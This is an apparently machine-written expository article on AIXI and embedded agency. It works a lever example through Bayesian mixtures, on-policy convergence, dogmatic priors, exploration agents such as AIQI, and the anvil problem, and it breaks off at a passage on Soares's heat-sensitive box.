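# What an agent expects from actions it does not take: AIXI and embedded agents

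## Background: histories, mixtures and two ways to treat an action

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner, a system that learns how to act from a reward signal. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. AIXI chooses an action by comparing the rewards it expects from each one available. It has a definite expectation for every possible action because its models of the world take actions as inputs from outside. An agent that is part of the world cannot supply its actions from outside, and researchers disagree about what such an agent should expect from an action it does not take. A statement of what would happen if the agent took such an action is called a counterfactual.

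A small example shows most of the difficulties. A lever is either live or dead, with probability 1/2 each, and its state never changes. Pulling it gives a reward of 1 if it is live and 0 if it is dead. Leaving it alone gives a reward of 0.6.

### Actions, percepts and value

At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment then returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and data packets, whose observations come from cameras and other sensors, and whose reward might come from a human supervisor. The history h is the sequence of actions and percepts so far, a₁e₁a₂e₂ and so on.

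A policy π is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, after every history. An environment ν covers the other half of the loop: after every history, and for whichever action comes next, it gives a probability for each percept. Multiplying the two along a history gives the probability that this policy in this environment produces that history:

ν^π(a₁e₁a₂e₂…) = π(a₁) · ν(e₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁e₁) · ν(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) · …

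Much of reinforcement learning assumes more than this, for instance that the latest observation contains everything relevant, or that the agent can recover from any mistake. Leike drops both assumptions, so any detail of the past may matter, and some mistakes, such as a robot driving off a cliff, can be permanent.

The value of a policy is the reward it can expect from now on:

V(π, ν, h) = (1 − γ) · E[ rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … | h ]

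Here rₜ is the next reward, and E is the average over the futures that π and ν produce after h. The discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less, and the factor 1 − γ keeps the value between 0 and 1. An optimal policy has the highest possible value after every history. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so pulling the lever is worth 0.5 and leaving it alone is worth 0.6. The optimal policy therefore leaves it alone.

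### Learning with a mixture

An agent usually does not know which environment it faces. A Bayesian agent starts with a list of candidates, gives each a positive weight, and predicts with the weighted sum. The candidates are action-conditional models: each gives probabilities of percepts for a supplied string of actions, and gives no probability to the actions. The notation is ν(e||a), where e stands for the string of percepts and a for the string of actions. The mixture ξ is then

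ξ(e||a) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e||a)

with the sum over all candidates ν. After each action a and percept e, Bayes' rule changes the weights:

new w(ν) = old w(ν) · ν(e | h, a) / ξ(e | h, a)

A model gains weight if it gave the percept a higher probability than the mixture did. *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a software demonstration of such agents, describes this as a generalisation of Karl Popper's conjecture and refutation. A model that gave probability 0 to what happened is permanently ruled out, like a refuted theory, while the other models gain or lose weight by degrees.

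The two candidates for the lever are "live" and "dead", each with weight 1/2. One pull is enough to tell them apart, since a reward of 1 leaves "dead" with weight 0. Leaving the lever alone keeps both weights at 1/2, because both candidates predicted 0.6 with certainty. Only percepts change the weights, and the action is just an input to the formula.

A pull gives information, so a patient agent has a reason to try it. One plan is to pull once, keep pulling if the lever turns out live, and otherwise never pull again. This plan is worth 0.5 + 0.3γ, against 0.6 for never pulling, so it is better whenever γ exceeds 1/3. At γ = 0.9 it is worth 0.77. An agent with γ below 1/3 never pulls.

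### Solomonoff's universal mixture

Two candidates are enough for a lever, but a general theory needs a list that leaves out as little as possible. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 proposal was, in effect, to include everything a computer program could generate. His M(x) is the probability that a universal computer's output begins with the string x when each bit of its program is chosen by a fair coin flip. The computer reads the program bit by bit and cannot erase what it prints. A ten-bit program that prints x adds 2⁻¹⁰, or 1/1024, to M(x), and a twenty-bit program adds about a millionth. Simple explanations therefore count for more, but every explanation that fits the data is included.

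Some programs print a few symbols and then stop, or run forever without printing another. The probabilities of a string's one-symbol extensions can therefore add up to less than the probability of the string itself. For example, a string might be followed by a 1 with probability 0.5, a 0 with probability 0.3, and nothing with probability 0.2. A probability assignment that permits this shortfall is called a semimeasure, and satisfies ν(x) ≥ Σ ν(xs), where the sum runs over the possible next symbols s. If there is no shortfall, it is an ordinary probability measure. These programs can't simply be removed from the list, because no general procedure identifies them. The missing 0.2 could be interpreted as the chance that the process ends, or as ignorance about how it continues. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports no strong argument that the missing probability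 tends to match an agent's chance of death.

We can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding each program's contribution when it prints x. The running total approaches M(x) and never exceeds it, but we can't tell at any stage how much is left to add. Functions that a program can approximate from below like this, even if the error is never known, are called lower semicomputable. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood et al., 2011) showed that M can also be written as a mixture over all lower semicomputable semimeasures. A universal mixture is a weighted sum over all models of a computable kind, with more weight on simpler ones.

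In the version for agents, each program also reads the agent's actions from a separate tape. It cannot read past action t until it has printed percept t, so percepts never depend on future actions. The sum over these programs is a universal mixture of action-conditional models, and AIXI is the agent that maximises expected discounted reward under this mixture.

### What a mixture learns, and on which histories

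Suppose the process that produces the data has weight 1/1024 in a mixture. The mixture then gives every string at least 1/1024 of the probability that the process gives it, so we say the mixture dominates the process. In general, Q dominates P if there is a constant c > 0 such that Q(x) ≥ c·P(x) for every finite string x.

Leike's treatment of deterministic processes shows how such a weak condition can limit prediction errors. Suppose we always predict the symbol to which the mixture assigns the highest probability. Whenever that prediction is wrong, the symbol that occurred had probability at most 1/2, so the mixture's probability for the whole string falls by at least half. The true process gives the string probability 1 throughout, so by dominance the mixture's probability can never fall below 1/1024. Ten halvings reduce a probability of 1 to 1/1024, so there can be at most ten wrong predictions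 in an infinite sequence.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the general result in 1962. If Q dominates P, then with P-probability 1 the largest gap between the probabilities that Q and P assign to any future event, given the data so far, shrinks to 0. The process may change over time in any way, as long as the mixture dominates it. Because convergence is guaranteed only with probability 1, it can fail on individual sequences. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Loef Random Sequences*, constructed individual random sequences on which some universal semimeasures fail to converge.

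A mixture dominates each of its components, since the component's weight can serve as the constant c. So for convergence, it is enough that the process producing the data has positive weight in the mixture. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) calls this condition the grain of truth, a phrase from the game theorists Kalai and Lehrer. Solomonoff's mixture always meets the condition when the predictor only observes a computable sequence, but the condition is much harder to meet when the data include the behaviour of agents who themselves use such mixtures.

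An agent differs from a spectator because it produces half of the history itself. Mixing the environments and then adding a policy π gives the same distribution over histories as adding π to each environment and then mixing, an equivalence that *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) includes in its definition of the mixture. So if the true environment μ has positive weight, the mixture with π dominates μ with π, and Leike derives what he calls on-policy value convergence:

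V(π, ξ, h) − V(π, μ, h) → 0, with probability 1, along the histories that π produces in μ.

A value is the average of a quantity between 0 and 1, so if two distributions differ by at most δ on every event, the values computed from them also differ by at most δ.

Both terms use the same policy π, and the histories are the ones π produces. The theorem therefore covers on-policy histories, those the agent's own policy generates, but not off-policy histories, those it would not generate. Suppose the lever is live and the agent's γ is below 1/3. The agent leaves the lever alone at every step, expects 0.6 and receives 0.6, so the theorem holds exactly from the start. But the agent also keeps expecting 0.5 from a pull that would give 1, and nothing it sees will correct the error. Leike points out that enough exploration removes the gap, since an action the agent sometimes takes is also on-policy.

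### A ratio and a function

The impatient agent's figure of 0.5 is wrong, but the agent has a figure at all only because of the kind of model it uses.

A joint model λ gives probabilities to whole histories, actions included. Meulemans and colleagues call such a model a universe, since it describes agent and environment together. It contains no separate rule for what follows an action. One has to extract "percept given action" as a ratio:

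λ(e | h, a) = λ(hae) / λ(ha)

If the model gives the action probability 0, conditioning on that action gives 0/0, which is undefined. An action-conditional model is a function that accepts any action, so it always returns a prediction.

To show this with two actions and two percepts, suppose that leaving the lever alone gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is still 0.6. Of the two joint models below, one describes an agent that is certain to leave the lever alone, and the other describes an agent that pulls it one time in a hundred.

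| | Action-conditional model | Joint model, agent certain to leave | Joint model, agent pulls 1 time in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pull, reward 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.005 |
| pull, reward 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.005 |
| leave, reward 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.594 |
| leave, reward 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.396 |
| total | 2 (1 per action) | 1 | 1 |
| reward 1, given pull | 0.5 | 0/0, undefined | 0.005/0.01 = 0.5 |

The total is 2 because an action-conditional model holds one complete distribution over percepts for each action and does not divide probability between the actions. The universal mixture of such models is therefore not a semimeasure over histories, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025) note in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Hutter's older term for these models was "chronological conditional semimeasures". Leike replaced "conditional" with "contextual" because the old name suggested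 a joint distribution that does not exist.

Multiplying an action-conditional model by a policy gives a joint model. To recover the action-conditional model from the joint one, Wyeth and Hutter multiply the ratios for the successive percepts, which works only if the joint model gives every history positive probability. Meulemans and colleagues call a similar requirement "a grain of uncertainty" and note that a mixture meets it if its list includes one universe that behaves uniformly at random.

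That guarantees an answer, but not necessarily a sensible one. If we change the last joint model so that the whole 0.01 for pulling goes to reward 0, the probability of reward 1 given a pull becomes 0, but every prediction about leaving the lever stays the same. Until the agent pulls, no evidence distinguishes the two versions. The ratio also creates a computational problem. Approximations of the numerator and denominator from below both rise, but their quotient may rise or fall, so the conditional probabilities of a lower semicomputable joint model need not be lower semicomputable.

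In a mixture of joint models, unlike a mixture of action-conditional ones, each model assigns a probability to the agent's action, so the action shifts the weights just as a percept does. The agent can accept this shift and treat its action as evidence about the world (conditioning), or leave the weights unchanged and treat the action as set from outside (intervening).

### Outside the world and inside it

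The two kinds of model correspond to two views of an agent. A Cartesian, or dualistic, agent is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through an action channel and a percept channel. Nothing in the environment can change its policy. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, and its computation takes place within that world. Its actions are facts about the world, which a sufficiently good model would predict.

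*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), an informal survey of the problem, illustrates the contrast with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he can treat as a function from button presses to pixels, so he can ask what any press would do. Emmy lives in the world she acts on and has no such function. Leike considers the Cartesian picture accurate for a program that plays chess or Go, but often false for agents in the real world. His thesis uses it anyway because he found the theory of decisions for embedded agents still underdeveloped.

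An embedded agent's own actions are among the things it has to predict, so a joint model looks like the natural choice. But as the agent gets better at predicting itself, its model gets closer to the column of the table where the entries for pulling are 0. To choose, the agent still has to compare pulling with leaving. What should it expect from the action it will not take, and what would make that expectation correct?

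## How AIXI predicts the results of actions it does not take (2000–2015)

AIXI's models accept any string of actions as input, so AIXI can calculate the rewards that would follow from actions it does not take. The calculation always gives a number, but its accuracy depends on the agent's starting beliefs and on what it has tried. AIXI can stay wrong about an untaken action forever.

### Environments as programs that read actions

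*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) models the agent and the environment as two computers connected by two tapes. The agent writes an action on one tape. The environment reads it and writes a percept on the other tape, which the agent reads before writing its next action. Each computer also has a private work tape that the other cannot read. The environment therefore receives only the action, not the computation that produced it.

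A deterministic environment is then a program q that turns a string of actions into an equally long string of percepts: q(a₁…aₜ) = e₁…eₜ. Hutter calls such programs chronological, since they print each percept before they read the next action. If we don't know which program we face, we give each one a probability. The probability of some percepts under some actions is then the total for the programs that would print them:

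ν(e₁…eₜ || a₁…aₜ) = Σ (probability of q), over all q with q(a₁…aₜ) = e₁…eₜ

The general definition drops the programs and keeps this structure. A chronological semimeasure ν gives a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of strings, and for every history and every next action aₜ it satisfies

Σ ν(e₁…eₜ || a₁…aₜ) ≤ ν(e₁…eₜ₋₁ || a₁…aₜ₋₁)

with the sum over the possible percepts eₜ. As in Solomonoff's mixture, the sum may fall short because the environment may stop. The condition applies to each action separately. It does not relate what follows a pull to what follows leaving the lever alone, so an environment can combine any response to the one with any response to the other.

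AIXI's candidates are all the lower semicomputable chronological semimeasures, and its mixture is

ξ(e||a) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(e||a)

where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies ν. The mixture can also take the form of a sum over programs:

ξ(e||a) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), over all programs p that print e when they read a

Here ℓ(p) is the length of p. Wyeth and Hutter give the two sums as equal up to a constant factor.

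The sum over programs makes it plain why an untaken action has a value. A program that reads actions from a tape will run on whatever the tape contains, whether or not any agent would ever write it. For the lever, let one program stand for "live" and another for "dead". With two steps to go there are four possible action strings, and each program gives a result for all four:

| Actions on the tape | Rewards if live | Rewards if dead |
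|---|---|---|
| leave, leave | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 |
| leave, pull | 0.6, 1 | 0.6, 0 |
| pull, leave | 1, 0.6 | 0, 0.6 |
| pull, pull | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The agent will take the actions in only one row, but it can fill in the whole table beforehand. The universal mixture has an entry like this for every action string and every finite percept string. The entry is never 0, because some program ignores its input and prints those percepts. The 0/0 that can occur in a joint model therefore cannot occur here.

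### Why the actions have no probability

In each row of the table, the probabilities of "live" and "dead" sum to 1, so the four rows sum to 4. With ten steps there are 1,024 rows, which sum to 1,024. In general, with |A| actions and t steps, the total of ξ over all histories can be as large as |A|ᵗ. It is also at least w·|A|ᵗ, where w is the weight of any environment in the mixture that never stops. With two or more actions, this lower bound exceeds 1 once t is large enough, so ξ is not a joint distribution over actions and percepts, whose total could never exceed 1.

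The failure also appears at a single step. A semimeasure over histories must satisfy ξ(h) ≥ Σ ξ(ha), where the sum runs over the possible next actions. But an action adds no percept, so it does not change the probability of the percepts so far, and ξ(ha) = ξ(h) for every a. With two possible actions, the sum is 2ξ(h), twice the maximum allowed.

Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, where he already noted that ξ is a probability distribution over the agent's inputs but not over its outputs. He gave this as one reason why AIXI does not reduce exactly to Solomonoff's predictor when its only task is to predict a sequence, and as one reason why error bounds for AIXI are hard to prove.

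ξ does not assign probabilities to actions, so turning it into a distribution over whole histories requires adding them. Wyeth and Hutter use 1/|A| for each action and remark that any other distribution would serve. Nothing in the environment model favours one choice over another.

### Why learning from percepts alone works like an intervention

After a history with actions a and percepts e, the weight of an environment ν is

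w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(e||a) / ξ(e||a)

Let π(a||e) be the probability that the agent's policy gives these actions when it receives these percepts. If we include the policy, π(a||e) multiplies both the top and the bottom of the fraction, because the policy is the same for every environment in the mixture, and so it cancels. The weights therefore don't depend on how likely the agent was to act as it did. When AIXI reaches for the lever, its belief that the lever is live is still 1/2, and that belief changes only when the reward arrives.

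A joint model can differ from AIXI when some feature of the room affects both the lever and the agent. Suppose that, as a result, the agent pulls nine times in ten when the lever is live and one time in ten when it is dead. Someone who sees the agent reach for the lever should then raise the probability that it is live from 0.5 to 0.9. A joint model with these numbers makes the same update and expects 0.9 from a pull, while AIXI expects 0.5. None of AIXI's candidates can represent the connection, because an environment program cannot read the agent's work tape and the mixture does not include the policy.

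An intervention on a variable removes whatever normally determines it and leaves the rest of the world unchanged. AIXI's models treat its actions as inputs from outside, so there is nothing to remove, and ordinary Bayesian learning from percepts gives the same answers as an intervention would. This is right for an agent whose actions do come from outside the world. Later critics objected that an agent inside the world has no separate tape on which to write its actions.

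### The AIXI formula

Suppose the agent lives until step m and wants the largest total reward. At step t it takes the action

aₜ = argmax Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₜ + … + rₘ) · Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the maxima run over the actions aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …, aₘ in turn, the sums between them run over the percepts eₜ, eₜ₊₁, …, eₘ, and the last sum runs over all programs p that print e₁…eₘ when they read a₁…aₘ. It is easiest to read from the right.

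- Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) is the mixture's probability for a complete history. Its first t − 1 actions and percepts are the ones that have already occurred, so a program that would have printed a different past contributes nothing. The formula does not divide by the probability of the past, because that number is the same for every candidate action.
- (rₜ + … + rₘ) is the reward from now until the end in that history.
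- Each Σ over percepts takes an average over what the environment might return.
- Each max picks the best action at that point, after the percepts before it and ahead of the percepts after it. The agent can therefore plan to react to what it finds out.
- argmax returns the best first action. AIXI carries it out, receives a real percept and does the whole calculation again.

The same rule can be written more briefly as a recursion. The value of taking action a after history h is V(ha), which is the average of the reward r plus V(hae) over the next percept e. V(h) is the largest V(ha) over all actions, and the value after step m is 0. Computer scientists call this alternation of averages and maxima expectimax. Hutter illustrates the need for it with a series of chess games in which the only reward comes from winning. An agent that maximised just the next reward would play very badly.

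To choose between pulling and leaving, AIXI's formula has to evaluate both actions and every later choice that could follow either one, including many that AIXI will never face. AIXI's counterfactuals are therefore ordinary terms of its decision rule. Like ξ, they are uncomputable. Hutter describes a bounded variant called AIXItl, which considers programs of length up to l that run for up to time t per step. AIXItl's own computation time per step is of the order t·2ˡ.

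### The lever with one step left and with two

With one step left, AIXI does not pull the lever, because it expects a reward of 0.6 for leaving it alone and 0.5 for pulling it. Its belief therefore stays at 1/2. The 0.5 is a correct average over its two candidates but matches neither, since a pull would have given either 1 or 0.

With two steps left and no discounting, the value of leaving first is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, because nothing learned in the meantime makes the final choice any different. Pulling first gives

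½ · (1 + 1) + ½ · (0 + 0.6) = 1.3

AIXI pulls first because it can then pull again for another 1 if the reward was 1, or switch to leaving for 0.6 if the reward was 0.

The order of the maxima and sums accounts for the difference. If the agent had to commit to both actions in advance, its best plan would be to leave twice, for 1.2. Pulling once, whether first or second, would be worth 1.1, and pulling twice 1.0. Pulling first is worthwhile only because the second maximum comes after the first percept, so the agent can use that percept to choose its second action. With ten steps left, pulling first is worth 7.7, and leaving every time is worth 6.

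A pull also corrects the agent's beliefs about both actions. Once AIXI has seen a reward of 1, it accurately expects 1 from another pull and 0.6 from leaving. It can therefore have an accurate value for an action it doesn't take. In this case the accuracy depends on the earlier pull and on the assumption that the lever's state never changes.

### What convergence leaves out

Once AIXI's policy is fixed, the agent and its environment together produce a single sequence, so the theorems about sequence prediction apply to it. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) uses this to derive on-policy convergence. The sequence contains only the actions the policy selects, so *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) limits the guarantee to those actions.

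*Exploration Potential* (2016) points out that an agent can predict the value of its own policy perfectly in the limit even if its model of the environment never approaches the truth. The agent may also never learn the value of the optimal policy. The same is true of an agent that, instead of using a mixture, selects a single model by minimum description length, which picks the model that gives the shortest combined description of the model and the data.

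For AIXI's choices to approach the best ones, its predictions would also have to converge for the actions it does not take. Hutter had defined a class of "uniform" environments, where the error about any alternative is at most a constant multiple of the error about the action taken. He could show that AIXI's wrong decisions become rare in these environments, at least with a bounded horizon. He also conceded that some relevant environments are not uniform. The lever is a simple example. While the agent leaves it alone, its error about leaving is 0 and its error about pulling is 0.5, so no constant multiple of the first error can bound the second.

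Suppose that one of two actions at the first step leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to a reward of 0 forever, with no hint as to which. Whatever rule the agent follows, it will choose wrongly in some environment. A sensible standard therefore can't penalize an agent for a single uninformed choice it can't undo. Strong asymptotic optimality, a more lenient standard, compares the agent's value with the best value still achievable from its current history, and requires the difference to shrink to 0 with probability 1 in every environment on the list.

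Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI fails to become asymptotically optimal in some computable environments, disproving an earlier conjecture that Meulemans and colleagues recount. In 2011 Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved that, for any ε below 1/4, no deterministic policy is guaranteed to end up within ε of the best achievable value. This theorem applies to AIXI whatever its prior, because AIXI is deterministic.

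### Dogmatic priors

A universal mixture depends on the choice of universal computer, because a program that is short on one computer may be long on another. This hardly matters in sequence prediction, where changing the computer changes the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter showed that the effect of this choice on AIXI is not limited in this way.

The construction relies on the fact that if a mixture gives part of its weight to a universal mixture ξ and the rest to any environment ρ on the list, it is also universal, because every environment still has positive weight. We can therefore put half of the total weight on an environment of our choice and still meet every formal requirement.

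Take any computable policy π, and let ν be the environment that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent does what π would do. At the first deviation, ν switches to a reward of 0 and stays there forever, a condition that Leike and Hutter call hell. Now choose a small ε and form the mixture

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

As long as the agent follows π, its percepts are equally probable under ν and ξ, so they cannot change the relative weight of the two. The normalised weights therefore stay at 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ.

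After some history, the agent can either follow π or deviate from it. Deviating has value 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its value under the mixture ξ′ is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. If the agent follows π, both components predict the same future, so the value is π's value under ξ. Whenever that exceeds ε, following π is the only optimal action. Leike and Hutter call ξ′ a dogmatic prior because the threat of hell makes AIXI follow an arbitrary policy π.

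The lever example illustrates this. Suppose the doctrine is "never pull", ε is 0.1, and there is a third candidate in which a single pull brings a reward of 0 forever. This candidate gets weight 10/11, and "live" and "dead" get 1/22 each. Leaving the lever is still worth 0.6, but a pull is now worth at most 1/22 · 1 + 1/22 · 0.6 ≈ 0.073. With the original beliefs, any discount factor above 1/3 was enough to make the agent try the lever, but now no discount factor is high enough. If the lever is live, the agent gets 0.4 less than it could at every step, even though it correctly predicts every reward it receives.

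The agent would disobey only if it came to expect almost no value from obeying, in this example less than 0.1. Otherwise it never takes the one action that would test its belief, so the belief persists.

For any computable policy and any tolerance, there is a universal mixture under which AIXI earns nearly the same as that policy in every environment, whether or not the environment is computable. If the agent has a finite lifetime, then for every policy there is a universal mixture under which AIXI follows that policy exactly. The choice of mixture also affects the intelligence measure that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007, which scores a policy by its average value over all computable environments with the universal weights. AIXI gets the maximum score if the measure and the agent use the same mixture, but if they use different ones, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum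 and a policy of doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

Leike and Hutter also constructed a prior with the opposite defect, for an agent with a lifetime of m steps. The first m bits of each program determine, step by step, whether the environment reads the agent's action as it stands or reversed. Averaged over all values of these bits, every action string leads to the same predictions. A one-step lever agent with this prior expects 0.55, the average of 0.5 and 0.6, whether it pulls the lever or leaves it. Every policy is optimal under this prior, so the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

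Hutter had also proved AIXI Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy has this property in the class of all computable environments, because these environments can attach any consequence to an action. If two policies differ, they choose different actions after some history. Some computable environment produces that history, then rewards the first policy's action and punishes the other's forever, so the second policy does worse there.

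### How contrived is a dogmatic prior?

One objection is that nobody would choose such a prior. Leike and Hutter call the computers behind both constructions unnatural and treat their results as a guide in the search for a natural one. The scrambled prior is the easier of the two to dismiss, because its computer has no programs of m bits or fewer and has to be rebuilt if the agent's lifetime grows.

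The dogmatic prior is harder to exclude. One proposed test of naturalness compares two computers by the length of the program that lets one imitate the other. Imitating the original computer on the dogmatic one takes about −log₂ ε extra bits, which is 10 bits for ε = 1/1024. Imitating the dogmatic computer on the original one takes about as many bits as describing the original computer, the policy π and the number ε, which is not many for a policy as simple as "never pull". A test that allowed only short imitation programs would therefore exclude complicated dogmas but not simple ones. It would also need a reference computer, which brings back the original question. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to single out natural computers without a reference, using the probabilities with which they simulate each other, but failed because the distribution he was looking for does not exist.

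The problem is not specific to Solomonoff's prior. Leike and Hutter note that any Bayesian mixture over environments that react to the agent can be given dogmatic weights. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike adapted the proof to lists of environments that do not contain the mixture itself. For every environment on the list, he gave much more weight to a copy than to the original. The copy behaves identically while the agent follows π but sends the agent to hell if it deviates.

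In a sequence prediction task that gives a reward of 1 for each correct bit, AIXI gets only a third of the available reward if it follows a doctrine that gets every third bit right, while random guessing would get half. In a bandit problem, where the agent repeatedly chooses among several levers ("arms") with unknown rewards, AIXI can keep choosing any arm forever if that arm's average reward is above zero.

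One exception is that an AIXI that looks only one step ahead does succeed at sequence prediction. When the doctrine calls for a bit that is clearly wrong, the agent expects almost no reward from obeying, so it has almost nothing to lose by risking hell. Shortsightedness doesn't help in general, though, because it also keeps an agent from trying the lever. Another exception is that a Bayesian agent becomes optimal in ergodic Markov decision processes if its horizon grows without limit. In these environments the latest observation contains everything relevant and the agent can always get back to where it was, so there is no hell and a sufficiently farsighted agent always has a reason to explore.

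AIXI acts optimally given its beliefs, but so does the dogmatic agent. If pulling the lever really did lead to hell, that agent would be right to avoid it. Nothing in its own history distinguishes that world from one where the lever does not lead to hell. AIXI's beliefs about actions it does not take are therefore just its prior, and Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of universal computer.

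### What exploration restores

Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to discounting. Because the agent values early rewards more, it has to start exploiting what it knows before it has learned enough to overcome the biases of its prior. An extra incentive to explore can fix this.

Lattimore's BayesExp (2013) adds deliberate bursts of exploration to a Bayesian agent. In every computable environment, and for any choice of universal computer, the gap between its value and the best achievable value, averaged over all steps so far, goes to 0. To achieve this, BayesExp has to take actions that are, by its own estimate, very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet this criterion by falling into a trap where nothing it does makes any difference, because its value then equals the best value still achievable.

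Meulemans and colleagues mention Thompson sampling as another remedy. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. In the dogmatic lever example, about one draw in 22 would be "live", and the agent would then pull the lever. If the lever is live, one pull proves it, but if the hell candidate is true, the agent loses all reward from then on.

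Yegon Kim and Juho Lee obtained a stronger guarantee in *A Model-Free Universal AI* for AIQI, an agent that has no model of the environment. AIQI learns to predict its own return, the discounted sum of the rewards over the next H steps, directly from the history and the next action. It uses a Bayesian mixture over return-predictors instead of environments. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted return, but with a small probability τ it picks an action at random.

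The agent sees a percept immediately but learns an action's return only H steps later. AIQI therefore inserts returns into its history at every Nth step, with N at least H, so that each return is complete before the agent has to predict the next one. It uses N separate predictors, one for each position in the N-step cycle, and rounds each return down to a multiple of 1/M.

For any tolerance ε, Kim and Lee give settings with which AIQI's value eventually stays within ε of the best achievable, with probability 1. With a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.1, their conditions allow a τ of 0.001, an M of 1,000, a horizon H of 66 steps and a period N of 104. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem of 2011, because that theorem concerns deterministic policies and AIQI acts partly at random. AIQI also ends up within ε of optimal under the Bayesian mixture, and AIXI is defined as the agent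 that is optimal under that mixture.

The proof depends on AIQI's random actions. With two actions and τ = 0.001, AIQI takes each action with probability at least 1/2000 at every step. If its predictions about its actual future are off by at most D, its predictions about what follows a pull can be off by at most about 4,000·D, because a larger error would push the overall error above D. D goes to 0 as the predictions converge on the agent's own path, so the error about pulling goes to 0 too. For a plan of several actions, the factor is multiplied by 2,000 at each step, reaching about 10¹²⁵ for a plan of 38 actions. The error still goes to 0 in the limit, but the theorem gives no useful idea of how long that takes.

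Random exploration does not protect against real hells either. AIQI will eventually try every action, including one that ruins it, and the criterion only compares what it gets afterwards with the best it could still get.

AIXI has one advantage over AIQI when the data come from another policy's behaviour. Suppose that opening a door gives no reward, pulling a lever behind it gives a reward of 1, and staying outside gives 0.3. An earlier policy sometimes opened the door and then pulled the lever one time in ten, so the average return after opening was 0.1. An agent that learns only returns will stay outside. AIXI learns how the door and the lever work, so it expects 1 from opening the door and pulling the lever, even though the earlier policy rarely did both. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail in this kind of situation even where some policy succeeds. Hutter had shown in 2002 that AIXI learns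 to act optimally from another policy's data whenever any policy can.

AIQI's guarantee also requires a grain of truth, but this condition is harder to meet than AIXI's. An action's return depends on what the agent does afterwards, so a correct return-predictor has to describe AIQI's own later behaviour. That behaviour depends on the mixture, which depends on which predictors are on the list. Kim and Lee's theorem assumes that the list contains the correct predictor, and they show that reflective oracles, a mathematical device that lets predictors refer consistently to themselves, can supply such a list. AIXI avoids this circularity because its candidates describe only the environment, and the maxima in its formula supply its future actions. AIXI still needs the true environment to be on its list, but a list of computable environments cannot include one that runs AIXI, because AIXI is uncomputable.

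## Why the input channel fails for an agent inside the world (2011–2015)

AIXI's environment programs read its actions from a tape and receive nothing else from AIXI. A computer next to the lever has no such tape. Its actions start as voltages in a machine that gives off heat, can break, and obeys the same physics as the lever.

Critics of AIXI often use one label, dualism, for at least three resulting difficulties. The world can affect the agent without sending it a percept. A complete model of the world already contains the computation that produces the action, which leaves nothing free to vary. And AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers. Fixing one of these need not fix the others. For example, a modest, computable agent could fit inside its own models, but a hammer could still break it. The arguments were mostly informal until 2025, when Wyeth and Hutter tried to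 prove that the failures occur.

### Effects that bypass the percepts

The best-known example is the anvil problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and early critic of AIXI, claimed that AIXI and its bounded variant AIXItl would at some point "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens" (quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Anvil Problem*). He reasoned that neither agent can conceive of an outside event that changes its own computation.

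AIXI's formula takes a maximum over actions after every possible percept, including a camera image of a falling anvil. It therefore assumes that the agent will always choose the best action and that the action will reach the world. The formula has no term for a future in which the computer choosing the actions has been destroyed.

Suppose the lever agent has two steps left and, on the first step only, can also drop an anvil on its own computer for a reward of 0.8. With the computer gone, the reward on the second step will be 0. AIXI calculates 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, because it plans to leave the lever alone on the second step. That beats the 1.3 it expects from pulling first, so it drops the anvil and ends up with 0.8.

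AIXI doesn't have to make this mistake, though. Its list also contains an environment in which every reward after the anvil is 0, whatever the agent does. If that environment has weight q, the anvil is worth 0.8 + 0.6(1 − q), which is less than 1.3 once q exceeds 1/6. So AIXI can represent the result of its destruction as a run of zeros, but not the reason for them, which is that its formula will no longer be choosing the actions.

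Nate Soares's *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015) describes a case where ordinary thinking is enough to cause an agent trouble, without an unusual event like the one in the anvil case. An agent faces a box that contains ten prizes. Action P takes the one prize the box allows each agent. Action X cracks the box open and takes all ten, but it requires the agent to reverse a hash, a function that is easy to compute forwards but takes a great deal of computation to undo. If the box's thermometer detects too much heat from the agent, the box destroys itself and the prizes, and the reward is 0 whichever action the agent takes. Otherwise P gives 1 and X gives 10.

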